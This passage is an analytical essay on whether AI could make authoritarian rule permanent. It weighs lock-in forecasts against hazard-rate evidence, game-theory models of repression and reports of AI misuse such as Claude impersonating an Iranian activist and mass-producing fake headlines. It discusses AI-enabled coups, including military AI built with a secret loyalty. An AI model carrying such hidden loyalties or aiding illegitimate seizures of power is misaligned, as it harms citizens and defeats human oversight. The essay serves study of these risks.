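The cheap labour that language models provide helps an organisation only if it is short of that kind of labour. Suppose a government's analysts find 600 suspects a week and its officers can visit 1,000 people. If language models raise the number of suspects tenfold, to 6,000, visits rise only from 600 to 1,000, because the officers can't make any more. In a weaker state with the same number of officers but only 50 suspects a week, the same tenfold increase would raise visits from 50 to 500. Similarly, if an activist group documents 50 abuses a week instead of 10,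 but foreign newspapers still report only five, the extra work may change little.

By this reasoning, governments with plenty of police but few analysts would gain the most, and Mali's may be one of them. Governments also have data that activists can't get, such as phone records and identity registers, and a model that summarises private calls is more useful to them than one that summarises news. Activists probably gain most when they already have damaging information and need to check it, translate it or publish it quickly.

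Opposition groups can also use language models to deceive or watch people. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators collected data from more than 500 social media channels and profiled people inside Iran, grouping them by details such as city, political alignment and arrest history. They also had Claude use about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. If Iranian intelligence obtained the profiles, it would have a list of suspects.

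In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines supporting the party of Sheikh Hasina, whom protesters had forced from power in 2024. Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved. The case shows how much one supporter of an opposition party can now produce, though not whether the headlines won the party any votes.

The published cases probably exaggerate governments' advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic look for users who break their rules, so their reports include a police officer who uses a chatbot to track Li Ying but not an exile who uses one to translate the footage Li publishes.

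## From measured effects to forecasts of permanent authoritarian rule

Researchers have measured the effects of surveillance AI over months or, at most, a few years. Some forecasters think AI could make authoritarian rule so stable that it lasts for centuries or indefinitely, which they call lock-in. They base this on what future AI might do rather than on the measured effects of cameras, so weak results for facial recognition do not refute it.

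### The argument for lock-in

The argument is older than modern AI. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised on Econlib (2005) a chapter on "the totalitarian threat" that he wrote for a book on global catastrophes. He noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war. Caplan asked whether these regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

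Caplan thinks that whether totalitarian rule lasts depends mostly on succession. In a post on Econlib (2010), he blames the Soviet collapse on "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev", and argues that a Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and kept power. In his view, future leaders lose conviction partly because they see how people live in freer countries. A totalitarian state could cut off that contact, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any move towards a world government, because future leaders would then have no freer country to see. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

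Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described a technology that could do what Caplan feared in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can store a detailed description of an institution's goals and keep it intact by comparing spare copies. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is only about 0.03%.
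2. AGI systems do not age, and the institution can copy them, so it never has to hand power to a new generation.
3. It can check later systems against stored originals, and replace any whose goals have drifted.
4. If it also has overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider can remove it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years. They claim this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume people will learn to build AGI that reliably pursues the goals they give it.

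The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He cites Confucianism, among other historical examples, which prevailed over rival schools of thought in ancient China and remained influential for some two thousand years. Many dynasties fell during that time, so the example also shows that values can last much longer than regimes.

More recent warnings focus on the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader whose AI systems were loyal to him alone could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocracies today can be only as repressive as their human enforcers will tolerate, and that AI could remove this limit. In its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*,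 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours sees "some chance" that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon allow powerful totalitarian states to achieve lasting stability, but considers this less likely than some other global catastrophes.

These forecasts depend on different assumptions:

| Forecast | Enforcers | Succession | Outside rivals | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Obey a ruthless leader | New technology solves it | A world government has replaced them | Leaders stay committed |
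| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | AGI that reliably pursues its goals | AGI does not age | The institution can defeat them all | Stored copies prevent drift |
| MacAskill | AGI that serves the dominant ideology | Exact copies replace old machines | One ideology prevails worldwide | Software preserves them |
| Amodei | Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance | Not essential | Weaker in AI | Not essential |

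Amodei's warning needs the fewest assumptions because a dictatorship can be almost impossible to remove for a few decades without lasting a million years.

### Succession, rivals and drifting values

The risk that a succession will end a regime is small in any one decade, but it accumulates over a thousand years. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a government that changes leaders every 20 years would go through 50 successions in a thousand years. With a 92% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. To have an even chance of surviving all 50, it would need a 98.6% chance of surviving each one.

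Caplan's history also combines two different outcomes. Both the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened, but only the Soviet regime later fell. A half-hearted successor may therefore end totalitarian rule without ending the regime. That would be good for the people living under it, but the Chinese case weakens Caplan's claim that mild leaders lose power.

No government is close to being free of outside rivals. The Taliban in 2001 and Saddam Hussein in 2003 lost power to foreign armies, which domestic surveillance could not have stopped. However, AI could weaken the dilemma Caplan describes. A state whose AI did most of its research might keep up with its rivals without sending its future leaders to study abroad, so it could isolate those leaders with less risk of falling behind.

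The claim about values is the hardest to test. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, later provided a much fuller argument, but storing a goal does not settle how to apply it. A country can keep every word of its constitution while judges change what the words mean. The paper suggests that an institution could put new questions to a stored copy of the founder's mind. That might preserve the founder's judgement, provided the copy can understand a world very different from the founder's own.

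### What closing the protest route would add

Hazard rates from present-day data can show how far a regime is from lasting a thousand years. A hazard rate is the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year falls during that year. The 41 collapses that Frantz and colleagues studied amount to a hazard rate of 3.8% a year, excluding regimes that foreign armies overthrew. If that rate stayed constant, a regime would last about 26 years on average (1 / 0.038).

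In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a magazine article based on the same research, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright count 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated 10 and elections 19. Coups removed about 9%, or four, which leaves 11 for everything else, such as civil wars, invasions and insiders changing the rules. The number for elections is uncertain because their working paper describes elections and protests as equally common. In both versions, protests account for 23% of the falls.

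If AI prevented every fall through protest and changed nothing else, the hazard rate would drop by 10/44, or 23%, and average survival would rise by 29%. If AI prevented only a quarter of those falls, average survival would rise by 6%, or less than two years. Even this smaller figure goes beyond the evidence from China, where Beraja and colleagues found that AI cut weather-driven unrest by about a quarter, not protests that threaten the regime.

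The table applies the same calculation to other routes:

| What AI prevents | Hazard rate per year | Average survival | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 26 years | 2% |
| A quarter of falls through protest | 3.6% | 28 years | 3% |
| All falls through protest | 2.9% | 34 years | 5% |
| All falls through protest or coups | 2.6% | 39 years | 7% |
| All falls through protest, coups or elections | 0.95% | 105 years | 39% |

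A regime has an even chance of lasting a thousand years if its annual risk of collapse, h, is about 0.07%, the solution to (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5. To lower the risk from 3.8% to that level, AI would have to prevent about 98% of collapses. A regime that could no longer be brought down by protests, coups or elections would still have only about one chance in 14,000 of lasting that long.

These figures depend on several assumptions, and some of them probably understate what AI could do:

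- *Protest matters only when it topples a regime directly.* Many of the 19 election defeats followed mass protest campaigns. If half of them would not have happened without protest, closing the protest route would raise average survival to about 47 years.
- *Coups stay rare.* If they again caused about a third of all falls, as they did before 2000, a system that exposed plotters would be worth much more to a ruler than the table suggests.
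- *Every regime faces the same risk each year.* Oman's regime dates from 1741 in the data that Frantz and colleagues use. At a constant 3.8%, it would have had about one chance in 44,000 of lasting until 2017. A few regimes are clearly much safer than the average, and AI could make them safer still.
- *The end of a regime is the end of authoritarian rule.* More than half of the regimes that break down give way to another autocracy, so authoritarian rule in a country can last much longer than any one regime.

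The calculation makes other assumptions that favour the regime. It leaves out that rulers who face mass protest are often weak in other ways, so a ruler whom AI saves from a crowd may soon lose power to his generals. It also assumes that AI does not help opponents or create new ways for a regime to fall. The 3.8% rate is based on only 41 events, but even half that rate would be about 27 times too high for a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

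### Why technology that helps protesters can also help rulers

Rulers and opponents both adapt to new technology, but the survival calculation treats AI as something that simply removes protests. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2021) uses game theory to study what happens when each side anticipates the other. In the model, technology makes it easier both for opponents to mobilise and for the government to stop them. The government chooses how much to invest in preventive repression based on what it expects the opposition to do.

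As a simplified example, suppose an opposition group has a 20% chance of building a mass movement if the ruler leaves it alone. The ruler would lose 100 units of whatever he values if a mass movement formed. Preventive repression uses up 25 units and stops nine movements in ten. His expected loss is 20 units if he does nothing and 25 + 2 = 27 if he represses, so he does nothing.

New messaging apps then double the group's chance of building a movement to 40%. The ruler's expected loss is now 40 if he does nothing and 29 if he represses (25 from the repression itself and 4 from the remaining risk of a movement), so he represses. The group's chance falls to 4%, even though the apps helped only the group.

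Dragu and Lupu's general result is similar. As technology improves, governments use more preventive repression and are more likely to stop opponents from mobilising. But the outcome in the example depends on the cost of prevention. If it cost 40 instead of 25, the ruler would still do nothing, and the apps would double the opposition's chance. Surveillance AI matters in this account because it can make prevention affordable for more governments.

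The model supports a lower hazard rate for regimes, but only through the routes that depend on mobilisation. It does not estimate the size of the reduction or cover palace coups. It therefore gives reason to expect movement towards the third row of the table, and further if fewer protests also mean fewer lost elections, but not to expect a thousand-year regime.

Dragu and Lupu use Egypt as an example in a later article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* Hosni Mubarak's government was poor at digital surveillance and fell to protesters in 2011, while Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's has invested heavily in it and has faced no comparable movement. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Egyptians had good reason to stay at home whether or not the government was reading their messages. Sisi took power in a coup after enormous protests in 2013, and his forces then killed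 hundreds of demonstrators in a single day.

They also suggest that better prevention may partly explain why torture and political killings have declined around the world, since governments use most violence against movements that have already formed. Frantz and colleagues found the opposite within dictatorships, where violence tends to rise with digital repression. Both could be right if prevention reduces massacres of crowds while helping police choose individuals to torture, but existing measures do not separate these two kinds of violence well enough to tell.

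Félix, Duarte and colleagues say in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that no comprehensive theory yet connects the evidence on AI and unrest to the survival of autocracies. They also object that most economic models of autocracy leave out how little dictators, their allies and their opponents know. The ruler in the example above knows that the group's chance has doubled, but a real ruler might not discover this until the crowd arrives.

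### Replacing soldiers, police and officials

Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch everyone else. According to Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, North Korea has one security employee or informant for every 40 citizens, while Chad under Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000. In a country of 16 million, those ratios would mean 400,000 people and 1,600 people. Software could give a government like Habré's much of North Korea's ability to watch people, without spending decades recruiting and training a secret police.

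East Germany had ample surveillance in 1989, but its regime still fell after the security forces let huge crowds march through Leipzig. AI surveillance does not solve the last-mile problem that Lian describes. The lock-in argument becomes much stronger if machines can also carry out the coercion.

Armed drones could keep a ruler in power without replacing all his soldiers. Suppose he needs 20,000 soldiers to clear the streets of his capital, but only 10% of his 100,000 would fire on a crowd. With only 10,000 willing soldiers, he falls. Drones that let each soldier do the work of one and a half would reduce the number he needs to about 13,300, which is still more than he has. If they let each soldier do the work of five, he would need only 4,000 and would stay in power. A researcher who studied the early drones would correctly find that they had not saved any rulers, but could be badly wrong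 to expect the same of the next generation.

In the same example, the ruler also faces a danger, because power now rests with 4,000 people instead of 20,000, and a smaller group can conspire more easily. If he replaces them as well, he depends on whoever controls the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that someone could build a secret loyalty into a military AI system, so that it would obey its official commander until the day of a coup.

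Even perfectly obedient AI has to be loyal to someone or something, and each choice creates a problem for lock-in. If the machines obey one man, his death leaves them without a commander. If they obey whoever holds his office, seizing that office becomes far more valuable, because the winner gets an army that always obeys. If they obey a fixed set of principles, they may refuse the ruler when he departs from those principles. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's institution avoids the first two problems by using fixed principles, so it locks in a set of goals but not necessarily a dictator's freedom to do as he likes.

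Developers could also train AI enforcers to refuse illegitimate orders. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help. If AI soldiers and officials behaved this way, replacing people with AI might not remove this check on tyrants. But a government that trains its own models can leave that instruction out, and Claude has helped security agencies whose requests looked like ordinary software work.

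Rulers depend on people for money as well as force. A government that taxes workers has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines produced most of a country's wealth, its ruler would be like an oil-rich monarch today, who can pay his supporters without asking much of anyone else. None of the studies of cameras and protest has measured this change, and it could matter more for a regime's survival than surveillance does.

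### How much weight the past effects deserve

One reason to doubt the lock-in forecast is that governments have used facial recognition for years without a clear gain in survival. Frantz and colleagues found almost no effect on collapse when they compared regimes with themselves over time. Cameras did not prevent mass protest in China or Iran, and the most serious threats to rulers usually involved soldiers or insiders. This evidence deserves considerable weight in a forecast of the next ten or twenty years. Even if AI made it impossible from tomorrow for protest to bring down a regime, an average regime's chance of surviving the next 25 years would rise only from 38% to 47%.

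Someone who takes the forecast seriously can reply that the studies cover the wrong technology, since the effects of a camera that helps police find an organiser are weak evidence for the effects of a system that replaces the police. This reply is sound too, but it means the forecast rests on an argument about future technology, with little direct evidence.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because forecasts for different periods depend on different scenarios. A forecaster might give a 95% chance to a future in which a regime has a 3.8% chance of falling each year, and a 5% chance to one in which AI enforcers reduce that annual risk to 0.01%. Her estimate that a regime will last a thousand years would be about 4.5%, almost all of it from the second future. That estimate would barely change if she lowered the annual risk in the first future to 2.9% because of a new study, but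 it would double if she learned that reliable AI enforcers were twice as likely as she had thought.

If a totalitarian world government were certain to emerge, its annual risk of ending would have to stay at about 0.3%, roughly a thirteenth of the current rate, to give it Caplan's 5% chance of lasting a thousand years. The record of ordinary dictatorships doesn't support so low a figure. To reach 5%, a forecaster has to believe that a world government, or a technology that solves succession, would fundamentally change the risk.

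### Evidence that would change the forecast

Several developments would make long-lasting entrenchment more likely:

- A government survives mass protest because machines do what its soldiers have refused to do.
- An autocracy cuts its police and army by half, relies on AI for the rest and keeps control through a serious crisis.
- AI exposes a coup plot whose members were not already under suspicion, and this happens in several countries.
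- A regime built around one man passes to AI systems or to a chosen heir without a struggle among insiders.
- Developers find a reliable way to verify whom an AI system obeys, and rulers can use it on their own forces.

Others would make it less likely:

- Security forces split over who controls the AI, or engineers switch it off during a coup.
- AI systems trained by authoritarian governments often refuse orders, leak secrets or fall to foreign hackers.
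- Regimes with the most advanced systems keep falling at about the same rate as similar regimes without them.
- Major military powers agree to keep people in charge of force against civilians, and keep to the agreement when they face unrest themselves.

The rate at which well-equipped regimes fall is the easiest of these to measure. If researchers followed 20 autocracies with advanced surveillance AI for ten years, they should expect about six to fall at a rate of 3.8% a year, or about two if AI had reduced the rate to 1%. A forecaster who initially gave the lower rate a 20% probability should raise that to about 46% if three regimes fell, and lower it to about 1% if six did.

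The researchers would also have to compare the 20 regimes with others of similar age, type and wealth, because the 20 might be mostly rich monarchies and established party states, which would probably have survived without the software.
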